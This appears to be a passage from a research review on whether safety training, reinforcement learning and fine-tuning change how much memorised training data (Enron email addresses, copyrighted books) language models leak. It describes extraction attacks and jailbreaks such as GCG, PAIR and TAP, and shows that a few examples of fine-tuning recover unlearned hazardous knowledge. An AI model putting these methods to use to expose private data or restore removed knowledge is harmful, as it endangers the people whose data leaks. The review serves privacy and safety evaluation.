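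cue overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

Suppose a web page gives a fax number as 555-0143 and then a phone number as 555-0142. The first six of the seven digits match, so the overlap is 0.86. A model that completes the phone number correctly may just have copied the fax number and changed the last digit.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, taken from web text in the models' training data. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The success rate was close to zero for email addresses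 with an overlap below 0.5.

This test is deliberately strict. It discards addresses the model could have guessed, but the model may have memorised some of those too, so the test can understate memorisation. The models were also much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1, and the Enron emails are famous and have probably appeared in pretraining data many times. A near-zero rate for ordinary web addresses in small models is therefore compatible with substantial recall of Enron addresses in a large one.

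Zhang and Mireshghallah tried to meet the objection in two ways. First, they removed every address that followed one of six standard patterns, such as first name, full stop, surname. This excludes the easiest guesses, but some helpful cues may remain. For example, the address jon.smith would pass the filter if it belonged to a Jonathan Smith. Ignoring the full stop and the space, six of the address's eight letters ("nsmith") appear consecutively in his full name, an overlap of 0.75. Reporting recall separately for addresses with high and low overlap would show how much these cues matter.

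Free recall puts no names in the prompt, but a model may still remember an Enron executive's name from news coverage and guess the address from the company's usual pattern. The researchers counted a listed address as real if it appeared anywhere in the emails, and they describe the pattern filter only for the 200 pairs. Some of the correct addresses in free recall could therefore be guesses.

The questions were the same before and after training, so cues could explain the main finding only if training had made the models better at using them. The filter makes this less likely, and for DeepSeek to gain 43 addresses this way, it would have had to become much better at guessing irregular addresses. Better access to memorised addresses seems more plausible, though the decoys were too hard to guess to provide a conclusive test.

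### Better access to stored facts

Other experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning helps models retrieve facts they already hold. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models recalled facts better than instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Prompts that guided the instruction-tuned versions through a hierarchy of related facts closed most of the gap, which suggests that the missing facts were already in their weights.

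Zhang and colleagues also trained models on facts that the models could not previously produce, then tested them on other facts that were common in pretraining data but hard to elicit. Recall of these other facts improved, even though their answers were not included in this training, so exposure to the answers during training cannot explain the improvement. They attribute it to the models repeatedly generating candidate answers during training.

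*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on factual questions by an average of about 27 per cent, in relative terms, across three families of models. It mainly moved correct answers from a low probability to being the model's first choice. The hardest training questions, the roughly 18 per cent with no correct answer in 128 samples taken before training, produced about 83 per cent of the gain.

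Such questions can still contribute because the model gets many more attempts at them during training. Suppose each attempt has a one in 500 chance of being correct. With Zhang and Mireshghallah's settings, the model would write 240 answers to that question over 15 passes, which gives about a 38 per cent chance of at least one correct answer even if the chance per attempt never rose. A correct answer usually has a large advantage over the wrong answers in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

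An email address that a model has memorised but rarely outputs resembles one of these hard facts. If training improves retrieval in general, it should make the address easier to elicit too. This explanation fits the Enron results, but the experiment did not test it directly. It had no comparison run that rewarded something else, such as arithmetic, so the rise may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from practice with facts.

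### Fine-tuning and verbatim recall of books

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues claimed in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that ordinary fine-tuning can also bring back memorised books. Their results for Llama 3.1 405B were part of a larger study of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They divided novels and other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each. They fine-tuned the three models to turn such summaries back into the original text, then tested them on 81 books not used in the fine-tuning.

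Each model wrote 100 versions of each excerpt from a book. Coverage, the main measure, is the share of the book's words that fell inside a match of at least five words with any of those versions. It reached 85 to 90 per cent for the most exposed books. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models averaged 48.5 per cent coverage on books by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 per cent and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

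Cooper disputes these coverage figures but not the longest passages. The first objection is that five-word matches can inflate coverage. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Pooling 100 outputs per excerpt also gives each model many chances to match a common phrase.

The summaries create a second problem, because a model can match the book's wording by following them. Cooper gives the hypothetical example of a summary saying that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to a marsh. A model might then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight consecutive words of the book. The match would count, because the study discarded only runs of at least five words that also appeared in the prompt. For GPT-4o, the released code also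 included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such matches more likely.

Cooper's third objection is that the study lacked the right negative control, a test on text that the models could not have memorised. The same procedure could be run on books published after the models' training data ended, with summaries of those books in the prompts. Any coverage would then come from chance or from the summaries. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses a control to set the standard of evidence in a different kind of test. It pairs each book in the training data with a similar control book and counts a passage as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than the passages in the control book. Only one passage from the thriller *Killer Instinct* met that standard for Llama 3.1 70B, so the model showed effectively no memorisation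 of the book.

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* comes closest to a reply to Cooper's critique. It adds checks relevant to each objection, though it does not cite the critique. One check assigns each matched word to the longest matching passage that contains it. The table gives the percentage of matched words at each passage length.

| Fine-tuning data | Average coverage of tested books (%) | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
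|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other books by the same author | 35.2 | 89.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Murakami's novels, tested on other authors | 48.5 | 76.6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

These figures largely support the objection to short matches. The usual minimum for extraction, about 37 words, falls within the 20–49 range. By that standard, the models fine-tuned on Murakami reproduced roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the average book by another author, instead of 48.5 per cent. But the share was much higher for some books, with passages of at least 50 words covering 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* for GPT-4o and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games*.

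Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage would arise by chance, by comparing each of 30 books with what the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1 per cent, well below the main results, so common phrases alone cannot explain those results. This comparison does not show whether a book's own summary helped the models reproduce its text, because the summaries described other books.

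The researchers also asked whether summaries that shared more wording with an excerpt led to more extraction. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. But they measured extraction by the longest match for each excerpt, whereas Cooper is concerned about the short matches that make up most of the coverage. The revised paper still has no test on books published too late for the models to have seen.

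The models sometimes reproduced passages from a different part of the book than the summary described. This is stronger evidence that they were recalling text, because a summary of one scene can hardly supply the exact wording of another. Such passages made up 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's matching passages longer than 20 words, 21.1 per cent of Gemini's and 14.3 per cent of DeepSeek's.

The study therefore shows that fine-tuning on one author's work can expose long passages by others, but not that it exposes most of a typical book. The attack is also an impractical way to obtain a book, because writing the summaries requires a copy of it and generating the text is expensive. Cooper estimates that generation with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 for the 81 books, or roughly $140 per book. The need for a copy does not necessarily stop someone looking for private data, because the Enron free-recall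 test required only access to the trained model.

### Would hardening have the same effect?

The hardening methods described earlier give models little practice in retrieving facts. R2D2, continuous adversarial training and latent adversarial training all raise the probability of a prewritten refusal. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement in recall to rewarding a model when it finds the correct answer among its own attempts, which these methods do not do. The refusal part of the loss should not make an email address easier to retrieve, and training a model to refuse requests for private information should make it less likely to answer them.

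Developers may still combine hardening with rewards for correct answers to harmless questions, so that the model does not refuse too often. Those rewards could make the model better at recalling memorised data, while its refusals hid the improvement. Suppose a model attempts 90 per cent of requests for an address and gets 15 per cent of its attempts right, so 13.5 per cent of requests succeed. Combined training might cut attempts to 30 per cent but raise accuracy to 37 per cent. Only 11.1 per cent of ordinary requests would then succeed, and the model would look slightly safer. But if accuracy stayed the same, a jailbreak that brought attempts back to 90 per cent would raise the success rate to 33.3 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent before the training.

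The training used to preserve ordinary behaviour during hardening could also make memorised text easier to elicit, depending on the training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Virginia Woolf's novels and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf had a similar effect to fine-tuning on Murakami, while machine-written stories had much less effect. They think Woolf's novels had this effect because the models had already seen them in pretraining. Cooper suggests that real literary prose may instead teach a model to turn summaries into more book-like wording, which could explain short matches but not long ones.

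If the pretraining explanation is right, using machine-written dialogues such as UltraChat as retention data should revive little memorised text. Reusing human-written text from pretraining is riskier, because it might bring back other passages as well as strengthening the model's memory of the reused ones. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, however, Gemini still reproduced 64 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale*, and DeepSeek reproduced 90. Only GPT-4o was tested on all the books before fine-tuning, so the stories may not have caused this.

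A developer might harden a model, test it for leakage, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its factual knowledge. The Enron results suggest that the reinforcement learning could undo some of the apparent protection against leakage without changing how often the model refuses. Leakage tests therefore need to be run on the final model, using both jailbreaks and ordinary requests.

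## Safety-trained models compared with their originals

The most direct way to test whether safety training changes leakage is to run the same extraction test on a model before and after training. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) did this for eleven pairs of models in *From Defender to Devil?*. Leakage fell in four pairs, changed by less than three percentage points in six, and rose sharply in one. Their test covers only pretraining data and does not reliably distinguish a memorised answer from a good guess.

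### The design

Meng and colleagues studied how a defence against one risk affects other risks. They took two sets of models and scored each model on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy.

For the first set, they applied six defences to each of three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Two of the six, DPO and Safe Unlearning, were safety defences. They kept only the versions in which the defence reduced its target risk about as much as it had in the study that introduced it. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, so serious damage to the models probably does not explain changes in leakage.

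The second set paired 14 defended models released by other researchers with their originals. Five of the 14 had safety defences, which included DPO, Safe Unlearning, Safe-RLHF (reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on text about dangerous topics.

The leakage test used the Enron emails. The researchers gave each model prompts such as "the email address of [name] is" and counted a response as correct only if it matched the real address exactly. Some prompts first listed other people's real names and email addresses as examples. The leakage score is the share of all responses that were correct.

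They tested each pair of models five times, with the same prompts and the same random seed for both models in each run, and then calculated:

relative change = (average score after − average score before) / average score before

A low starting score inflates the relative change. For example, the RMU model's leakage rose by 7.7 per cent, but by only 0.7 percentage points. The table therefore gives the scores as well as the relative change, all in per cent. The first six rows show models that the researchers trained, and the other five show released models.

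| Defence | Original model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0 | 15.7 | −21.2 |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.9 | 37.5 | −12.7 |
| DPO | Gemma 2 2B | 52.0 | 36.9 | −29.1 |
| Safe Unlearning | Llama 3.2 1B | 20.0 | 22.6 | +13.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.9 | 44.6 | +3.8 |
| Safe Unlearning | Gemma 2 2B | 52.0 | 52.0 | +0.1 |
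| Safe-RLHF | Alpaca 7B | 51.6 | 50.0 | −3.1 |
| DPO | Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 56.8 | +2.3 |
| Safe Unlearning | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 33.8 | 54.1 | +60.1 |
| Safe Unlearning | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| RMU | Zephyr 7B | 9.1 | 9.8 | +7.7 |

DPO lowered leakage in all three models that the researchers trained themselves, but not in the released Llama 2 model. Safe Unlearning did not lower it in any of the five models tested. The leakage score changed by less than three points in four of them and rose by 20 points in the released Mistral model. The effect on leakage therefore depends on both the type of defence and the model.

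### How firm the differences are

Meng and colleagues used a paired t-test to decide which changes were larger than chance would explain. The test takes the difference between the two models in each of the five matched runs and calculates:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √5)

With five pairs, a change is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if t is above 2.78 or below −2.78. By this test, the paper classifies the three DPO reductions as significant, along with the Safe Unlearning increases in the two Llama models and Mistral.

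The largest DPO reduction can't have passed the significance test unless one of the reported standard deviations is misprinted. Across the five runs, leakage had a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points for the original Gemma model and 11.1 for the DPO version. The standard deviation of the differences must then be at least 14.6 points, however closely the two models' scores rose and fell together. With an average difference of 15.1 points, t can be at most about 2.3 in absolute value, which is too small to be significant with five runs.

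A spread of 25.6 points is also surprisingly large. If a model has a 52 per cent chance of getting each address right, and the answers are independent, its score would vary that much between runs only if each run contained about four answers. Something other than the recall of individual addresses probably changed between runs, such as the format of the model's replies.

The Mistral result has the opposite problem, in that its five runs agreed with each other to three decimal places both before and after the defence. Repeating the test therefore added no information. The 20-point rise is too large to be a rounding error, but a t-test is meaningless when scores don't vary between runs.

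The seeds changed only the random sampling during text generation. Five runs with the same prompts can't show whether the result would hold for other people's addresses, or whether training the defended model again would produce the same change. Variation across addresses or training runs could easily be larger than the increases of 2.6 and 1.6 points in the Llama models after Safe Unlearning.

### Memory, guessing and willingness to answer

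The scores are surprisingly high for such small models. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's reinforcement learning experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 initially recalled the addresses of 15.5 per cent of the people it was asked about, even with many attempts per person. Gemma 2 2B, which is more than 200 times smaller, scored 52 per cent here.

The most likely reason is that the models were guessing. Zhang and Mireshghallah had removed addresses that followed standard patterns, but the examples in this test could show a model such a pattern, which it could then apply to the next name. Alpaca, Vicuna and the Safe Unlearning version of Vicuna all averaged 51.6 per cent, although Alpaca and Vicuna had different training. That could be a coincidence, but matching scores would also be expected if all three could guess the regular addresses and few others.

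The score also depends on how often the model gives an address, because a refusal or an evasive reply counts as a failure. Suppose the Safe Unlearning version of Mistral always gave an address and was right 54.1 per cent of the time. The original could have stored the same information and still scored 33.8 per cent if it gave an address in only 62 per cent of its responses. In that case, hardening would have made the model more likely to give an address without changing what it had stored.

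Two released versions of Mistral v0.3 had been fine-tuned to reduce gender bias, one on model answers and one with DPO. Their leakage scores rose by 33.0 and 39.5 per cent. Neither was trained to resist jailbreaks, so the score can rise without jailbreak hardening. Instruction-tuned Mistral models may answer this kind of prompt more readily after any further fine-tuning.

Safe Unlearning also includes ordinary fine-tuning, since its training data contain ten UltraChat dialogues for every harmful request. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method, warn that fine-tuning on such dialogues alone can weaken a model's existing safety training. They compared their defended models with controls trained only on the dialogues, and the same comparison would be useful here. If Mistral's leakage score rose as much after training on the dialogues alone, the unlearning could not be responsible for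 the increase.

Meng and colleagues trained control models on harmless data, school mathematics problems, using the same number of training steps, learning rate and batch size as the defence. The controls showed smaller increases in risk than the defended models, or none. In one case a fairness defence raised the measured risk by 35.7 per cent and the control raised it by 10.1 per cent. But the controls covered only four cases, all fairness or privacy defences, and none measured the extraction of email addresses. For safety defences, they therefore don't separate the effect of the defence from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

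Willingness to answer may also explain why DPO lowered leakage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DPO made Llama 3.1 refuse 8.8 or 35.6 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, depending on the DPO settings, while the control refused 4.0 per cent. A model that refuses more often will also reveal fewer addresses. By contrast, leakage did not fall after DPO in the released Llama 2 model, whose original was a base model with no refusal training. Refusals are probably not the whole explanation, because Safe Unlearning made Llama 3.1 refuse 29.6 per cent of the same requests but did not lower the model's leakage score in the later tests.

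### When direct questions and extraction disagree

A developer might check privacy by asking a model for private information and counting refusals. Meng and colleagues included such a test, which describes an imaginary situation and asks for someone's personal details. Its results often did not match those of the extraction test.

Both the original Mistral model and the Safe Unlearning version refused every privacy question, but the extraction score rose from 33.8 to 54.1 per cent. In Llama 3.2 1B, Safe Unlearning reduced the share of privacy questions answered from 5.0 to 3.4 per cent, while extraction rose slightly. In Gemma, it raised the share answered from 2.4 to 31.2 per cent, and extraction did not change.

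The two tests can disagree because they measure different things. A model can fail the first by inventing a phone number for an imaginary person, which exposes nobody, and can pass it by recognising that a question asks for something private, regardless of what the model has memorised. The extraction prompts in the second test look more like a list to complete than a request for a secret, so they may not trigger the refusal that a direct question would. However, extraction succeeds only if the model produces a particular real address.

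This mismatch complicates the explanation based on willingness. Mistral still refused to answer any direct privacy questions, so if it became more willing to give out addresses, it did so only on the completion prompts. Researchers could resolve this by counting how often each version gave any address in response to those prompts, or by calculating the probability that each version assigns to true addresses that a model could not guess from a pattern.

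### Shared neurons and a possible remedy

Meng and colleagues also looked inside the models for a reason why a defence against one risk should affect another. They examined individual units in the models' feed-forward layers, which they call neurons. For each risk they chose a token that signals the unwanted behaviour, such as "Yes" when a model approves of an invasion of privacy. They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to that token's probability P. If v is the neuron's usual activation:

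attribution = v × (average slope of P as the activation rises from 0 to v)

They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, between 0.3 and 2.2 per cent of the total, and compared the lists for two risks. They raised and lowered the activation of every neuron on both lists and recorded the effect on each token. They call a neuron conflict-entangled if raising its activation increases one risk and reduces the other. Each of the seven cases they studied had between 30 and 185 such neurons.

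In the five cases where a defence had worsened another risk, resetting the entangled neurons' activations in the defended model to their values in the original model reversed between 21.5 and 94.8 per cent of the rise in the token's probability. Resetting randomly chosen neurons from the same layers reversed at most 3.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the entangled neurons contribute to the side effect, though in some cases most of it came from elsewhere.

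Their remedy, Conflict-Aware Freezing, freezes the weights attached to these neurons while the defence trains the rest of the model. In the same five cases, it removed 35 to 196 per cent of the increase in the other risk. A figure above 100 means that the risk ended below its original level. The researchers did not compare this with freezing the same number of random neurons, so some of the benefit could come from restricting training in general.

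None of this work covers the leakage of training data. All five cases with freezing involve fairness or privacy defences, which affect approval of privacy violations, compliance with harmful requests and failure to recognise bias. The only safety defence among the seven cases is DPO on Llama 3.2 1B, which had the side effect of making the model agree with fewer biased statements. The method would also need some adaptation to study leakage, because every person's address is different and no single token can stand for all of them.

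### Copyrighted text after R2D2

Unlike the safety defences in these comparisons, R2D2 trains against an adversary. *HarmBench* contains a small extraction test of it, which uses the benchmark's 100 requests for copyrighted text. The test detects copying with hashes, short codes computed from the protected text, so that the benchmark does not have to distribute the text itself.

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison for R2D2 because both were fine-tuned from the same Mistral base model and both were trained on UltraChat for ordinary conversation, although R2D2 was not built from Zephyr itself. The table gives success rates in per cent for the standard harmful requests and the copyright requests. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several rewordings of the request at once, and PAP uses persuasive arguments.

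| Attack | Harmful requests, Zephyr | Harmful requests, R2D2 | Copyright, Zephyr | Copyright, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 83.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| PAP | 31.1 | 20.7 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

R2D2 almost eliminated compliance with direct harmful requests but had only a small effect on direct requests for copyrighted text. It greatly reduced copying under GCG, the attack used in its training. Under PAIR, TAP and PAP, R2D2 reproduced protected text about as often as Zephyr did. Where it copied more often, the difference was only two or three requests out of 100, which is no evidence that hardening made copying easier.

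These results suggest that R2D2 affected when the model recites a text much more than whether it can. PAIR and TAP could not have recovered the passages if hardening had erased them. The test is coarse, however, because a model with 7 billion parameters has memorized few of these texts well enough to reproduce them, so both models score close to the bottom of the scale.

There seems to be even less evidence on the other main adversarial methods, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. No published study appears to have compared extraction or membership inference before and after jailbreak hardening with either method.

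### Aiming latent adversarial training at memorised text

Latent adversarial training can also make a model less likely to reveal what it learned in pretraining, if developers aim it at that material. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to strengthen unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge. Here the opponent's perturbations make the unwanted text more probable, instead of a harmful answer, and the model learns to give that text a low probability anyway. For each token of the text to be forgotten, with p_δ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, the losses are:

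opponent's loss = −log p_δ(token | preceding text)

model's loss = −log(1 − p_δ(token | preceding text)) + retention terms

Ordinary hardening has no such term for pretraining text, so the results show what the technique can do to chosen material but do not measure the side effects of hardening a model against jailbreaks.

In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B Chat. They built on Who's Harry Potter, a method that fine-tunes a model on a version of the books with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones. They added a term that penalises the model for predicting the original text, and then added the perturbations.

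They measured the model's remaining knowledge of the Harry Potter books with a familiarity score. The model continues prompts related to the books, and GPT-4 grades each continuation. A continuation earns 1 point if it reveals a name or detail unique to Harry Potter, 0.2 if it only introduces typical themes such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these grades. To make the test harder, they asked in Spanish, used a jailbreak prompt, or supplied summaries or excerpts from the books.

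| Test | Original | Who's Harry Potter | With penalty | With penalty and perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summaries supplied | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Excerpts supplied | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

Adding the perturbations lowered the score in every test, but the simpler methods had already removed most of the familiarity. The reduction was smallest with excerpts, the test closest to a real extraction attempt, where it was well within the margin of error. Accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge also fell slightly, from 46.7 per cent in the original model to 43.9 per cent.

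The familiarity score measures extraction only indirectly. A long passage recited from the books would usually contain a character's name and earn a full point, so scores this low make frequent recitation unlikely under these prompts. But a few lines of dialogue copied word for word would earn nothing if they contained no names, and a fact about Hogwarts would earn a point even if it were stated in new words. A prefix test on the original text, or the token probabilities for it, would show much more clearly whether the model can reproduce the books.

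A low score also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined the earlier Who's Harry Potter model, which had no latent adversarial training. It used probes, small classifiers that try to read the correct answer from a model's internal activations. On easy questions about the books, the probes did about as well on the unlearned model as on the original Llama 2, and they could find correct answers even when the unlearned model answered wrongly. On hard questions, supervised probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model than on the original, but still better than the original model's own answers.

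The benefit of the perturbations may also depend on how many weights the training can change. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, as many hardening methods do, and also changed how they limited the size of the perturbations. The perturbations then lowered familiarity much less. With summaries supplied, the score was 0.119, against 0.130 without perturbations. Because the experiment made both changes at once, the adapters may not be the cause of the smaller drop.

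A second set of experiments tested whether removed knowledge would return. The researchers used Zephyr 7B and a collection of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology and computer security, on which guessing gives 25 per cent. After unlearning, they trained the model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the material it was supposed to have forgotten, and took the best score along the way. These are the results for biology, using an unlearning method that penalises the model for predicting the dangerous text:

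| Version | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after retraining on two examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without perturbations | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| With perturbations | 26.9 | 55.4 |

The original model scored 62.5 per cent. Without perturbations, two examples completely reversed the unlearning. With perturbations, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, but retraining still recovered about 80 per cent of the lost accuracy. Averaged over both subjects and two unlearning methods, retraining closed 74.7 per cent of the gap to the original model without perturbations and 59.9 per cent with them.

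Two examples contain far too little biology to teach a model the answers to a broad set of questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Latent adversarial training made that knowledge harder to recover, which gives some protection against an attacker who can only send prompts. Anyone who can fine-tune the model could still recover much of it, even though the training targeted it directly.
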